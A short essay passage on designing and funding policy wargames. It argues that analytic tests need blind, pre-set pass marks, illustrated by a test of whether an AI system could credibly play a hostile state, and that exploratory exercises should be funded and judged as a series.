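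An exercise that tests something needs a pass mark. In November 2025 the US-based National Security Institute ran a wargame about an Arctic crisis with NATO defence attachés, to test whether an AI system could credibly play a hostile state. The Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) calls it an "analytic test". The organisers of such a test could mix the AI system's moves with human experts' moves and ask attachés to rate them without knowing which were which. They could decide beforehand that the system fails if its average rating is more than a point below the experts' average. The test wouldn't depend on whether the crisis was likely.

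Some organisers would call every exercise exploratory to avoid a pass mark. Funders can deal with this by allowing organisers of an exploratory exercise to report that players raised a problem or suggested a plan, but not to cite the session as evidence that the plan works. RAND's European exercises look exploratory, so Shamir and colleagues can fairly report that officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance. To show that thresholds help, the organisers would have to run the crisis again, giving thresholds to some groups and not to others.

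Funders should also expect many exploratory exercises to produce no new findings. If they cancel a series after one disappointing session, organisers will soon start choosing safe topics. Funders could instead judge ten sessions together and ask whether the confirmed discoveries were worth the total cost.
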